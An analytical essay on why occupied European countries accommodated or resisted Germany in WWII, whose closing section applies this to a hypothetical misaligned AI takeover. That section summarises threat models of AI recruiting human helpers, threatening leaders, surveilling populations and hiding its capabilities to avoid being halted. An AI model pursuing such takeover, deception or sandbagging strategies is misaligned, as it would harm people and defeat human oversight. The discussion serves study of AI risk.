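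John Connelly, an American historian, replied that even Friedrich's cases did not make Poland a collaborationist country. In Grabowski's summary of the exchange, Connelly also rejects the common view that Poles avoided collaborating only because Germany gave them no chance. He argues that German planning before the war had assumed Polish cooperation, and that the terror followed Poland's refusal to compromise. He contrasts the *Baudienst* with the SS volunteers from Denmark, France, Ukraine and elsewhere.

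Connelly is right that Germany made Poland an offer and Poland turned it down, but this was in 1938 and 1939, when Poland had an army and hoped for British and French help. That refusal cannot explain why Germany would not deal with the Poles after October 1939, because France and Norway had also refused German demands and fought, and Germany still sought a French government and negotiated for a Norwegian one. Germany's plans to settle Poland and use the population as labour explain it better. The SS comparison is also weak, because Germany recruited Danes and Ukrainians but did not want Polish units. Connelly notes that the Germans took Polish help reluctantly and preferred Ukrainian, Lithuanian and Latvian auxiliaries.

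Individual refusals also mattered. According to Polish accounts, the Germans sounded out Wincenty Witos, a peasant leader and former prime minister, about heading a government, and he declined. In 1944, when Germany did want Polish support against the advancing Soviets, a handful of writers and parts of the far-right National Armed Forces cooperated, and local Home Army units around Nowogródek, in the east, accepted German weapons to fight Soviet partisans. These arrangements were limited, and by then Germany had spent five years killing Poles and was losing the war.

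Poland therefore lacked a Quisling in 1940 more because of Germany's decision than its own. If Germany had offered Poles the terms it offered the Danes, it would probably have found respectable men willing to govern, since Poles did cooperate at the levels where Germany allowed it. Poles showed their refusal more clearly in what they did even though they had no offer to reject, above all in the size of the underground and the secrecy that so many people kept.

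Other scholars attacked Friedrich's article on different grounds. Wandycz, a historian at Yale, asked why Friedrich had left out the Jewish police in the ghettos if he defined collaboration so broadly. Cienciala accused Friedrich of claiming that "the Poles" had helped to exterminate the Jews. Friedrich answered that he had meant certain groups and individuals.

### A political weapon

After 1944 Polish communists accused the Home Army of collaboration to discredit it, while still boasting that Poland had produced no Quisling. Madajczyk (2010), in *„Zdrada i kolaboracja” jako polskie „Flucht und Vertreibung”*, writes that Poles usually say "treason and collaboration" together, and that the paired phrase is almost useless for analysis. He cites another historian's observation that after 1989 people paid attention to the accusation mainly when it concerned those who had served the Soviets.

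Gross reopened the question of collaboration with the Germans in 2000 with *Neighbors*, his book on Jedwabne. Connelly remarks that Gross had once studied wartime Polish society with a somewhat romantic fascination but now criticised it bitterly. Polish researchers followed with detailed studies of how Jews in hiding had died. *Complicity and the Holocaust in Eastern Europe* (Fulbrook, 2022) describes how nationalist movements and some governments in the region have distorted this history to protect an image of national innocence.

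In January 2018 the Polish parliament voted to make it a crime, with up to three years in prison, to falsely blame the Polish nation for Nazi crimes. It dropped the criminal penalties in June after protests from Israel and the United States. In February 2021 a Warsaw court ordered Barbara Engelking and Jan Grabowski, the editors of a large study of Jews in hiding, to apologise to the niece of a wartime village head whom the study had linked to the deaths of Jews. An appeal court overturned the order that August.

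## What separated accommodation from resistance

In the summer of 1940 most people in western Europe obeyed the Germans. By the summer of 1943 Norwegian teachers had defeated Quisling's plans, large numbers of French, Belgian and Dutch men were hiding from labour drafts, and crowds in Danish towns were fighting German soldiers. The Channel Islands never had an underground army, whereas Poland had one almost from the start of its occupation.

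Seven conditions might explain these differences. The table covers six, and its entries on political divisions and violence are rough judgements. It leaves out the seventh, how long people expected Germany's victory to last, because nearly everyone in western Europe had the same expectation in June 1940.

| Case | German terms | Legitimate authority | Divisions before defeat | Forced labour in Germany | Violence against non-Jews | Cover and ways out |
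|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Own government until August 1943 | Stayed and governed | Slight | No general draft | Light until 1943 | Flat; Sweden by boat |
| France | Own government; south unoccupied until November 1942 | Stayed and governed | Deep | From 1942 | Mostly after attacks | Hills; Spain and Switzerland |
| Netherlands | Officials kept their posts; prisoners of war freed, then recalled | Abroad | Slight | From 1942 | Mostly after strikes and attacks | Flat; no neutral border |
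| Belgium | Officials and company directors kept their posts; hoped-for food never came | King a prisoner, ministers abroad | Deep, over language | From October 1942 | Mostly after attacks | Some forest; no neutral border |
| Norway | Offer of a native government, which Germany withdrew | Abroad | Slight by 1940 | No general draft | Mostly after strikes and attacks | Mountains; Sweden |
| Channel Islands | Own courts and parliaments throughout | In London, which told officials to stay | Slight | None | No islander executed on the islands, but many foreign labourers died there | None |
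| Poland | None | Abroad, with secret departments at home | Deep | From 1940 | Constant | Forests |

Many of these entries record German decisions. According to Mlakar, most researchers consider the occupier decisive because it chose whether to allow, seek or demand cooperation. Germany chose partly on racial grounds and partly according to how much trouble it expected, so the columns are not independent.

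### Terms, kept and withdrawn

Countries that got better terms from Germany generally began resisting later. Denmark kept its government and stayed quiet for three years. *Initial Choices and Conditions* adds that Denmark's fairly favourable place in the German war economy helped keep it relatively prosperous for the first couple of years. Poland got no terms, so Poles who obeyed had little to lose by resisting.

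In Norway, large refusals followed the German decision to withdraw the offer of a native government, and in the Netherlands they followed the decision to recall freed prisoners of war. People also learned from these reversals that further obedience might earn them nothing. But the Amsterdam strike of February 1941 fits neither pattern, because the strikers were mainly protesting against what the Germans were doing to other people.

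In Stockholm, Danish government bonds lost about two-fifths of their value in the week after the invasion, but regained it within a year as it became clear how much self-government Denmark would keep. *Why Does Sovereign Risk Differ for Domestic and Foreign Investors?* (Waldenström, 2006) compares Danish bonds in Copenhagen and Stockholm. Controls on moving money had cut the two markets off, so only Danes held the bonds in Copenhagen and only Swedes held those in Stockholm. Waldenström reasoned that a Danish government would go on paying Danish savers, whose votes it needed, even if it stopped paying foreigners. After August 1943, the savers had no such government to influence. He found that such political changes explained a significant part of the price gap between the two markets. The Copenhagen exchange limited daily price falls to one percentage point during the war, but his tests suggest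 that this had no lasting effect on the gap.

### What people expected

Bond prices can also show how long investors thought German dominance would last. Suppose a bond will be worth 100 if the government that issued it survives and pays, and 10 if it doesn't. If we ignore interest and any reward for taking risks, a price of 40 means buyers think the chance of payment is one in three, because a third of 100 plus two-thirds of 10 is 40. If the price falls to 30, they think the chance is only two in nine. Unlike a diarist or a prefect, a buyer who guesses wrong loses money, and nobody can rewrite the price after the war.

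Frey and Kucher (2000), in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, studied the monthly Zurich prices of bonds that governments had sold in Swiss francs before the war. The Swiss government did not control prices or trading, though it closed the exchange in May and June 1940. Frey and Kucher used a statistical test to find the months when prices shifted abruptly, and only then looked for events that could explain them. The table gives the main wartime shifts relative to the average of all government bonds in Zurich, except for the 1940 figures, which compare prices before and after the closure.

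| Month and event | German bonds | French bonds | Belgian bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939, invasion of Poland | −39% | −25% | −10% (dated to August) |
| May–June 1940, conquest of the west | No figure | −31% | −35% |
| December 1941, Pearl Harbor | −5% | No shift | No shift |
| November 1942, Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad | −7% | No shift | No shift |
| February 1943, German surrender at Stalingrad | No shift | No shift | +10% |
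| June 1944, Normandy landings | No shift | +16% | +6% |
| February 1945, Yalta conference | −34% | No shift | No shift |

After the victories of 1940, German bonds returned to their pre-war level but did not rise above it. Frey and Kucher think that investors expected peace and a return to normal. This gives some support to Scavenius, Colijn and others who planned for a German Europe, since investors in a neutral country did not foresee an early German collapse either. But French and Belgian bonds also began to recover once trading resumed. French bonds never fell below a fifth of their face value, although France stopped paying interest in November 1942. Buyers evidently saw some chance that France would become independent again and pay its debts. German bonds fell steadily from the second half of 1941, more than a year before the surrender at Stalingrad.

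*How Government Bond Prices Reflect Wartime Events* (Waldenström and Frey, 2002) also found a turning point at Stalingrad in Stockholm prices. *Markets work in war* (2004) compares the Swiss and Swedish exchanges and reports considerable but incomplete agreement. Two separate markets are unlikely to have made the same local mistake, although investors in both countries could have read the same news agencies' reports. *Using financial markets to analyze history* (Frey and Waldenström) argues that written sources are often biased and rarely represent the wider public. In its data, investors partly anticipated the invasion of Norway.

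But investors did not represent the wider public either, and nobody knows who they were. They cared about politics only as far as it affected repayment. A German bond's price could fall because Germany was losing or because its government, which disliked foreign debt, seemed likely to stop paying, as it did in June 1943. Monthly data also make it hard to separate the effects of different events. Frey and Kucher say they never found two important events in the month before a shift, yet in November 1942 the Allies also landed in North Africa. Above all, buyers in Zurich could read a free press, while Danish dockers depended on censored newspapers and the BBC.

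Oosterlinck (2003), in *The bond market and the legitimacy of Vichy France*, studied the occupied more directly, through French investors. He compared Vichy bonds with the old 3 per cent *rentes*, French state bonds that a post-war government was less likely to disown. The difference between them therefore reflected investors' expectations about both who would win the war and whether the next French government would honour Vichy's debts. It shifted more often with political events than with major battles, so investors seem to have considered who would rule France as well as whether Germany would lose.

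The growth of resistance partly matches the prices. Britain's survival in the autumn of 1940 made some people cautious, including Belgian directors whom German banks were courting, but no mass refusal followed. The largest refusals in France, the Netherlands and Denmark came between February and August 1943, after Stalingrad. Armed resistance expanded most after the Normandy landings.

But several refusals came too early for this explanation. The Amsterdam strike took place months before German bonds began their long fall, and some Norwegians were preparing for decades of occupation when they began to organise. Deák notes that Poles and Ukrainians went on fighting the Soviet Union after 1945, in what he calls a completely hopeless struggle, while Germans submitted to their occupiers. This suggests that people sometimes resist even when they expect to lose. But some of the fighters hoped that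 the western powers would soon go to war with Stalin, which makes the comparison less clear.

### When Germany took the workers

In France, the German surrender at Stalingrad and the labour draft came in the same month, so French events can't show which mattered more. Luxembourg and Denmark help because the two causes did not coincide there.

Germany introduced compulsory military service in Luxembourg in August 1942, three months before the Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad, and a general strike followed at once. Mlakar reports that only a little over 11,000 of the more than 15,000 men called up joined the army. A military draft differs from a labour draft, but it put a similar demand on families. Belgians also began hiding to avoid forced labour in Germany late in 1942. In Denmark, the strikes of August 1943 came after the great German defeats but without any general draft. Mass disobedience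 could therefore follow a draft while Germany still looked strong, or follow German defeats without a draft.

The draft made obedience dangerous, and people who would never have attacked a German soldier learned to break the law together by hiding the men who evaded it. Peter Liberman argues that wages and ration cards make industrial societies easy to control. His argument applies well to one man hiding alone, but it is weaker once an underground organisation can supply him with stolen cards.

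Evading the draft still fell far short of armed resistance. Germany also did not always use force to get the labour it needed. In 1941, for example, Belgian strikers received a pay rise.

### Governments and old quarrels

Having a government in exile did not reliably lead to resistance. The Dutch, Norwegian and Polish governments all went abroad, but Dutch officials complied far more than Norwegian teachers or the Polish underground. *Initial Choices and Conditions* explains how exile could make accommodation easier. In the Dutch case, the queen was to defy Germany while officials looked after the population. Neither disputed the other's loyalty, so an official could work under Seyss-Inquart and still think of himself as serving the queen. The French, by contrast, had to choose between Pétain and de Gaulle, each of whom accused the other of betraying the country.

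People seem to have cared more about who gave them orders from day to day. A Dane, a Frenchman or a Jersey clerk obeyed familiar officials who had held legal office before the war or received power from a lawful parliament. From September 1940 a Norwegian received many of his orders from ministers whom almost nobody had voted for. But Germany decided whether to use familiar officials, so their effect is hard to separate from that of Germany's terms.

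Political divisions before the war affected whether French leaders left the country. Reynaud brought Pétain and Weygand into his weak coalition to broaden it, and they turned against him. Weygand had kept no troops in reserve for a retreat to North Africa. When Reynaud cited the Dutch example, Weygand asked how a prime minister could compare himself with a queen, when the Republic had had a hundred prime ministers in seventy years. Another minister said he would rather see France become a Nazi province than a British dominion. Dutch generals had no comparable quarrel with their constitution, and General Winkelman fought on and capitulated as his government wished.

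Divisions within a country had less effect on how much people accommodated. Denmark's parties cooperated with Germany through a coalition of national unity, while deeply divided Poland produced a huge resistance. Old quarrels had more effect on what people tried to achieve by collaborating. Vichy used collaboration against the French left. In Belgium, according to Mlakar, the largest Flemish nationalist party took posts among the secretaries-general and throughout the lower administration because it wanted a Dutch-speaking state. Léon Degrelle, the leader of the French-speaking fascists, declared that his people were Germans and led a legion of them on the eastern front.

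### Control, reprisals and terrain

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that civilians mostly cooperate with whichever side controls the place where they live, whatever their earlier loyalties. His theory does not depend on national character or politics. He tested it on villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where Greeks fought one another under German occupation in 1943 and 1944.

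Kalyvas divides territory into five zones, from complete control by one side, through evenly contested villages, to complete control by the other. Armed groups need informers to find and kill particular opponents. Where one side has complete control, few opponents remain to denounce. In evenly contested villages, informers keep quiet because the victim's friends can take revenge. He therefore expects most killings of particular opponents to happen where one side is stronger but its enemy still has supporters. Indiscriminate violence, which strikes people regardless of what they have done, tends to help the other side because obeying no longer makes anyone safer.

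His theory fits much of the wartime evidence. German control in western European towns was nearly complete until 1943, and so was outward compliance. In Poland the Germans controlled the streets, but the underground could kill informers, so helping the Germans was also risky. In the French hills German control weakened in 1943 and 1944, and the *maquis* could ask villages for food. The Channel Islands fit less well. Germany had complete control there, yet denunciations were common, because islanders had private grudges and no armed group could punish informers. The theory also does little to explain strikes. The walkouts in Amsterdam, Hengelo and Odense began in towns where the Germans had plenty of power, and the strikers did not need to hold territory.

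In the west, reprisals mostly followed a strike or attack, so people had a reason to restrain their neighbours. People in Poland had less reason to do so, because the Germans punished them whether or not anyone had resisted. Harsh reprisals could also suppress open defiance without restoring obedience. Amsterdam's workers did not strike again when the deportations began in 1942, and after the shootings of May 1943 Dutch workers returned to the factories while many ex-soldiers went into hiding.

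Terrain affected armed bands far more than other kinds of resistance. The flat, crowded Netherlands was hopeless for guerrillas, but the Dutch held large strikes and hid many thousands of people. Denmark was just as flat and had extensive sabotage. A neutral neighbor may have helped more than mountains did, since Norwegian and Danish fugitives could reach Sweden. The Channel Islands had neither hiding places nor a neutral neighbor, but their garrison was so large that the effect of terrain can't be isolated.

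### From neutrality to resistance

Roger Petersen, another political scientist, asks how the same person can move from obedience to armed resistance. His *Resistance and Rebellion* (2001) deals mainly with Lithuanians under Soviet rule in the 1940s. His scale runs from −3 to +3, with zero as neutrality. At +1 a person takes part in unarmed, loosely organised acts such as painting slogans or joining a demonstration. At +2 he supports or belongs to a local armed group, and at +3 he joins a mobile unit. The negative numbers measure similar steps towards the occupier.

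Each step has its own causes. Resentment, shared symbols and the safety of a crowd can move people from zero to +1. Moving to +2 usually requires a close community in which people trust one another and feel obliged to return favours. Threats from comrades, reluctance to abandon earlier sacrifices, and wishful thinking can keep fighters going when they have little chance of success. This helps explain the post-war partisans whom Deák mentions.

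Whether the first person to act gains the safety of a crowd can depend on small details, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978. In a version of his example adapted to the Aryan declaration, each of 100 clerks will refuse to sign once a certain number of colleagues have refused. The first clerk needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. Each refusal prompts the next, and all 100 refuse. If the second clerk needs two instead of one, the first refuses alone and the other 99 sign. An outsider would call the office heroic in the first case and servile in the second, though the clerks' opinions are almost identical.

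The Norwegian teachers solved this problem by sending the same text on the same date, while Dutch officials each filled in their forms alone. Organisation is therefore an eighth condition, and it can differ within one country, as it did between Norway's teachers and its police.

### What seven cases can separate

If each of the seven conditions could only be present or absent, they could combine in 128 ways, but there are only seven cases from the war. A historian can find a combination that fits all seven and still be wrong. Germany also set several of the conditions together, which makes their effects hard to separate. It gave Denmark good terms, left its government in place and used little violence there, partly for the same reasons, and did the opposite in Poland. Nobody can say how Poles would have behaved if they had been offered Danish terms but still faced the violence they did. The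 French town studies tried to separate one condition from the rest, but they could not measure the effect of expectations that every town shared.

Changes over time within a country are better evidence than differences between countries, because a country's culture, terrain and old quarrels stay roughly the same. They suggest that people's behaviour depended most on what obedience gained them. When Germany demanded their sons or withdrew earlier concessions, many more disobeyed. Politicians and directors sought agreements in 1940 because they expected a lasting German victory, and the loss of that expectation encouraged the refusals of 1943. But expectations weren't decisive everywhere, since some people refused while Germany was winning. Organisation influenced whether discontent became a strike or stayed private. Political divisions mainly affected the purposes of collaboration, and terrain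 mainly affected armed groups. The effect of keeping a native government is the hardest to isolate, because in these seven cases it nearly always came with better terms.

### Did accommodation protect people?

Officials across Europe claimed that they had protected the population by staying at their posts. Jewish survival rates are the hardest test of that claim, because Germany intended to kill all Jews. The rates below are rounded from commonly cited estimates, which differ slightly. The Channel Islands had too few Jews to calculate a useful rate.

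| Country | Jews, approximately | Survived | Native authority when mass deportations began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7,500 | 99% | Permanent secretaries; the government had just resigned |
| France | 320,000 | 75% | Vichy government |
| Norway | 2,100 | 65% | Quisling's government |
| Belgium | 65,000 | 55–60% | Secretaries-general under a German military administration |
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 27% | Secretaries-general under a German civilian commissioner |
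| Poland | 3.3 million | About 10%, mostly in the Soviet Union | None above the municipal level |

The political scientist Ethan Hollander argues that more Jews survived in countries where high-ranking officials stayed in office and collaborated. Where those officials refused or the Germans removed them, Germany replaced them with its own staff or obedient appointees. Some collaborators cared about their Jewish fellow citizens, but others were slow or careless with orders they had no enthusiasm for. Deporting their own citizens also hurt leaders of nominally independent states politically. Some officials in German satellite states extorted money from Jews and would have lost this income by deporting them.

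France offers evidence for the political mechanism. By the usual estimates of the two groups' sizes, about 13 per cent of Jews with French citizenship were deported, compared with close to 40 per cent of foreign Jews. But Vichy also supplied the police who arrested the foreign Jews, and the size of the country and the Italian zone made survival more likely whatever Vichy did.

Denmark and Norway do not fit Hollander's argument neatly. The Danish government had resigned before the Germans tried to deport the country's Jews, although three years of cooperation had delayed the attempt. In Norway, the Germans appointed Quisling and he obeyed them, yet a higher share of Jews survived than in Belgium because many could cross into Sweden.

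The Netherlands is the hardest case for Hollander, because its senior officials stayed in office almost everywhere but its Jews had the lowest survival rate in western Europe. He can answer that Seyss-Inquart had taken over the ministers' powers, so the Dutch officials no longer amounted to a state that could refuse. That was fair by 1942, when Rauter told the secretary-general of the interior not to interfere. But Belgium also had secretaries-general without ministers above them, and the survival rate of its Jews was about twice as high. The main difference between the two German regimes was that the SS and police had much more freedom under Seyss-Inquart than under the military administration in Belgium, which worried about public order. The Netherlands also had more complete population registers and no neutral neighbour.

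Local differences further complicate national explanations. In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), Marnix Croes stressed that survival varied greatly between Dutch municipalities, although all had the same commissioner and the same kind of registers. He attributed part of the variation to how zealously the German security police hunted people in hiding. In Belgium, the mayors of greater Brussels refused to hand out the yellow star, while police in Antwerp helped with round-ups, and a much larger share of Antwerp's Jews died. Belgian officials remained in office in both cities under the same military administration, so what they agreed to do mattered at least as much as whether they stayed.

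Hollander's correlation may also partly reflect German priorities. Germany left governments in place where it wanted quiet and goods, and it often hesitated to disrupt those countries by deporting Jews. It destroyed the Polish state because it planned to destroy much of Polish society. Jews in Denmark might therefore have fared better than Jews in Poland even if Danish officials had done nothing to help them.

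National survival rates also omit victims in other countries. The rates for Denmark and Belgium exclude the Poles, Russians and Jews whom the German army helped to kill, even though Danish meat fed that army and Belgian factories worked for Germany throughout the occupation. Hollander himself points out that Germany let collaborating officials stay only because they served it faithfully in other ways, and that they contributed indirectly to its violence elsewhere.

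## Would people accommodate a militarily superior AI?

Everyone who came to terms with Germany in 1940 was dealing with other people, who needed food and workers and could still lose the war. An AI might need neither and be much harder to defeat. Suppose an AI system pursued aims its makers had not intended, showed that it could defeat the armed forces sent against it, and then demanded that people comply. No AI system has done this, but writers on AI risk have argued over whether some people would help such a system, whether it would need their help, and whether the rest would unite against it.

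Words such as "aims" and "promise" need care when they refer to a machine. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, defines an AI's preferences by what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner life. That definition is enough here, because a government facing such a system would have to respond to its behaviour.

### People who might help

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs with no more than human abilities could overpower humanity by their numbers. Using another researcher's estimates, he calculated that the computers that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. At first, people could still find most of these computers and switch them off. The AIs would therefore need property that nobody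 would think to shut down, and human helpers to rent or buy it. Karnofsky thinks they could recruit helpers through manipulation, deception, threats, or genuine promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. They might also threaten political leaders, or make a deal with a government to protect their territory. Other countries might then hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small states today.

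Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want power and asks only whether they could get it, so he offers no evidence on how many people would agree to help them. Some helpers would not be collaborators in any sense that historians use. A landlord who rents a warehouse to a front company, for example, has made no choice about an AI. People who help because an AI makes them a genuine promise come closest to the wartime cases. Danish ministers and Belgian directors accepted a bad settlement because they expected Germany to run Europe and wanted a tolerable place in it.

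An AI might not need many helpers. The French intelligence list of active collaborators included about one person in 400, which would be 150,000 people in a country of 60 million. An AI would need far fewer than that to rent some buildings.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) examines three conquerors who led small forces and relied on local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. At the final siege of the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Europeans. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with modest advantages in technology and diplomacy can sometimes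 conquer large territories, so a takeover by a fairly weak AI is less implausible than people think. He calls the cases suggestive and says they prove nothing about AI.

Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. His best counterexample is Albuquerque, who had no help from plague or civil war, though Albuquerque wanted only ports. Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors had few failures is weaker. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survivors reached Mexico.

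The motives of Cortés's allies are more relevant to AI than the cause of the Aztec defeat. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, joined him against the Aztecs, whom they had fought for decades. Few can have foreseen Spanish rule over the whole region. The Spanish later broke their treaties and subjugated their allies, as Kokotajlo points out, although Tlaxcala kept its own town government and some privileges for generations. People in occupied Europe also used a conqueror against rivals at home. Vichy suppressed the French left, and Flemish nationalists took posts in the Belgian administration. If an AI offered factions an advantage over their rivals, some would probably accept.

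Some people in online debates about AI safety argue that siding with an AI could be rational. An AI that expected to win would have a reason to reward its helpers, because rewards would attract more of them, and it might keep its word better than governments do. Critics reply that an AI that is still weak would behave the same way whether or not it intended to keep its promises. Some people also expect users to help out of affection for an AI companion. That would be a form of collaborationism, which was rare in occupied Europe.

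### An AI that needs nobody

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. A ruler would no longer need these people if AI systems loyal to him could do all their work. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail because machines would take over the work. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped him to power. This would require AI far more capable than today's, and robots that can match soldiers and manual workers. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

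Davidson and his colleagues write mainly about human coup leaders, but their argument about dependence also applies to an AI acting for itself. Workers cannot strike at a factory that runs without them, whether a human or an AI controls it. The Norwegian teachers won because Quisling had nobody else to teach his ideas to children, and a regime with capable machines could have replaced the teachers.

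A human leader's route to power applies less well to an AI. A president already has the authority to order robots for his army, while an AI with aims of its own would have to get people to install it in the army or break into systems already installed there. The Forethought report describes one way around this. A human might seize power with AI systems that secretly pursued other aims, and rule until those systems seized power from him. People would then first accommodate a human ruler, much as they did in the 1940s. The report adds that people are less likely to stage a coup with AI systems that are obviously misaligned, meaning that their aims conflict with what their makers wanted. An AI that had already fought an army would be obviously misaligned.

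Karnofsky and the Forethought researchers mostly have different stages in mind. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, connects the two in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says an AI would be vulnerable early on because it would rely on large, visible server farms and global supply chains. It would need fewer allies if it could quickly make them much stronger. Human help would therefore matter most to an AI while it was weakest, when people would have the least reason to think it would win.

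People might not recognise that stage when it came. In Mohseni's model, a highly capable AI that expects people to halt it does better by appearing less capable if tests are unlikely to expose the pretence. An AI that hid its strength might reveal it only when it no longer needed much help.

### Uniting against an attacker that isn't human

Many discussions of AI risk assume that humanity would be on one side, but few writers argue for this at length. Patel comes closest in his questions to Shulman. He suggested that governments would rather lose most of their population than surrender power to an AI, since they would know that it wanted to take over. He also doubted that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman answered that a government facing certain death now might prefer to accept an AI's promises, which could turn out to be true. He added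 that an AI could tell each government that if it refused, another would accept.

The war offers some support for Patel's view, though he doesn't draw on it. In 1940 the British still had their own government to rally behind, while the Dutch at home did not. If an AI had destroyed a country's fleet but didn't yet run any of its ministries, people there would be in something like the British position and would quite likely rally behind their government.

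A threat to everyone might also make accommodation less likely. Most non-Jews in western Europe could expect to survive if they obeyed, and Germany could rely on that expectation. The fighters in the Warsaw ghetto revolted once they knew that obedience meant death. If people believed that an AI meant to kill or enslave all of them, very few would have a reason to comply.

But an AI could promise to spare some people, and they might believe it. Shulman describes one that spreads a deadly disease and protects only those who surrender. An AI could also act against one country at a time, and the others could hope to be spared. Not everyone would regard it as an enemy, either. Karnofsky discusses readers who ask whether AIs might have rights and whether an AI victory would be so bad. Shulman mentions the argument that AI systems never elected the officials who govern them. Foreign rule offended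 nearly everyone in occupied Europe, yet most people obeyed. People might rally more strongly at first against an AI because it isn't human, but the wartime evidence gives little reason to think they would keep resisting if it offered tolerable terms.

### Terms that people could not check

An AI might be able to offer far more than Germany did, including new medicines, wealth and protection from its own attacks. Providing these might also take only a small share of its resources. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

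People may not be able to rely on such terms, because a party that is growing stronger has trouble making a believable promise. Once it is stronger, nothing forces it to keep its word. Mohseni models this in two steps. People first choose whether to halt an AI's development, and if they let it continue, they must accept whatever terms the stronger AI then offers. They halt if they expect those terms to be worse than what they already have, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. A binding promise would solve the problem, but the AI might later outwit whoever enforces it.

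In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that war between AI and humanity is especially likely because an AI's abilities are hard to measure, its workings are hard to interpret, and its power could rise suddenly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives a reason for optimism. AIs might be much better than people at proving their intentions, for example by letting others inspect copies of themselves. That would help another AI more than a government whose experts could not understand what they were inspecting.

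People accommodated Germany even when its promises were weak. Norwegian politicians negotiated on assurances that Hitler soon overruled, and Belgian firms kept producing in return for protection that no German had agreed to. People who fear something worse may accept an offer they only half believe, so one of the safer predictions is that generous terms from an AI would encourage accommodation. The effects of a broken promise are less certain. In Europe, many people stopped obeying when Germany withdrew its concessions, and their refusal hurt Germany because it still needed them, but an AI might break its word only after it had stopped needing anyone.

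### Permanence and rescue

People would probably expect an AI's rule to be permanent more strongly than they expected Germany's to be in 1940, and this would make them more likely to accommodate it. Three great powers were still beyond Germany's reach in 1940, but an AI that had defeated every major army would have no such rivals. The Forethought report suggests that rulers with advanced AI could stay in control indefinitely, and an AI acting for itself would not grow old.

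Armed resistance would also be harder. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had outlasted a much better armed opponent. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position but were held back by legal, ethical and reputational constraints. He thinks an AI that controlled a territory could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones, and that an insurgency would then fail. The Dutch and French men who hid from labour drafts survived because farmers and neighbours kept quiet, but their silence would help much less against that kind of surveillance.

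Some people might still refuse to accommodate the AI, as the Amsterdam strikers refused to accommodate Germany when it looked unbeatable. Other AI systems that people still controlled could also oppose it, as the Allied armies opposed Germany, though nobody knows whether those systems would be strong or reliable enough.

The effect of permanence is fairly clear after a defeat, but it could be the opposite before the AI had won. A French general in 1940 could tell himself that a lost war was a temporary misfortune, as it had been in 1871. A government that thought defeat would be final would have more reason to fight early, while it still had a chance.

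### The need for labour

Germany's need for workers gave people in occupied countries some leverage, and it also led to labour drafts that turned many of them against the occupation. Mohseni's model can be used to calculate how such leverage would shrink as an AI needed people less. It divides the world's resources between people and an AI that doesn't care about them. The AI could produce a share θ (theta) of its full output without human help. Human cooperation is worth the remaining share, 1 − θ, and the AI would never gain by giving people a larger share of resources than that.

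If AI technology makes resources five times as productive in human hands, then by Mohseni's formula people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce 70 per cent as much without people as with them, it could give them up to 30 per cent of resources and be no worse off than if it worked alone, so both sides could benefit. If it could produce 90 per cent as much without people, it would give them at most 10 per cent, and they would be worse off than before AI. The AI's overall power doesn't change this limit, because it increases what the AI could produce alone and what it gains from cooperation in the same proportion.

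Even when a good arrangement is possible, people may not get it. An AI with a strong bargaining position would pay only enough to keep them working. People could threaten to do damage, for example by destroying chip factories, but the threat would become less effective unless the damage they could do grew as fast as the AI's output.

The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful about lasting cooperation. It suggests that an AI might explore many kinds of mutual benefit before choosing hostility, and that some would resemble domestication, with humans as the animals. Mohseni answers this kind of argument by pointing to horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers collapsed once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

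If an AI did not need human labour, people would lose the power to bargain or strike, which would make them more likely to submit. But the AI would also have no reason to force them to work in its factories, so the demand that did most to create mass disobedience in France, Belgium and the Netherlands might never come. Both effects depend on how fully machines could replace people, which nobody knows. They also assume that the AI would have some use for people's obedience. An AI that wanted only land and energy might have no reason to offer terms, and people would then be in a position closer to that of the Poles than that of the Danes.

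### Familiar governments

The German occupiers found that people obeyed their own officials more readily than foreign ones, and an AI might take advantage of this too. Shulman thinks some states might surrender to it, and human factions pursuing their own interests might do much of the subjugating of everyone else. He also thinks an AI with access to enough private information could threaten leaders personally, by proving that it knew where they were and could have them killed.

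The Spanish conquests show that ruling through a native leader can help conquerors but doesn't always prevent revolt. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting, and according to Kokotajlo the emperor's troops probably held back partly to save his life. Pizarro gave orders through him for months, then killed him and ruled through others. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements before it faded. In Mexico, Cortés ruled through the captive emperor for a while, but the capital rose against the Spanish.

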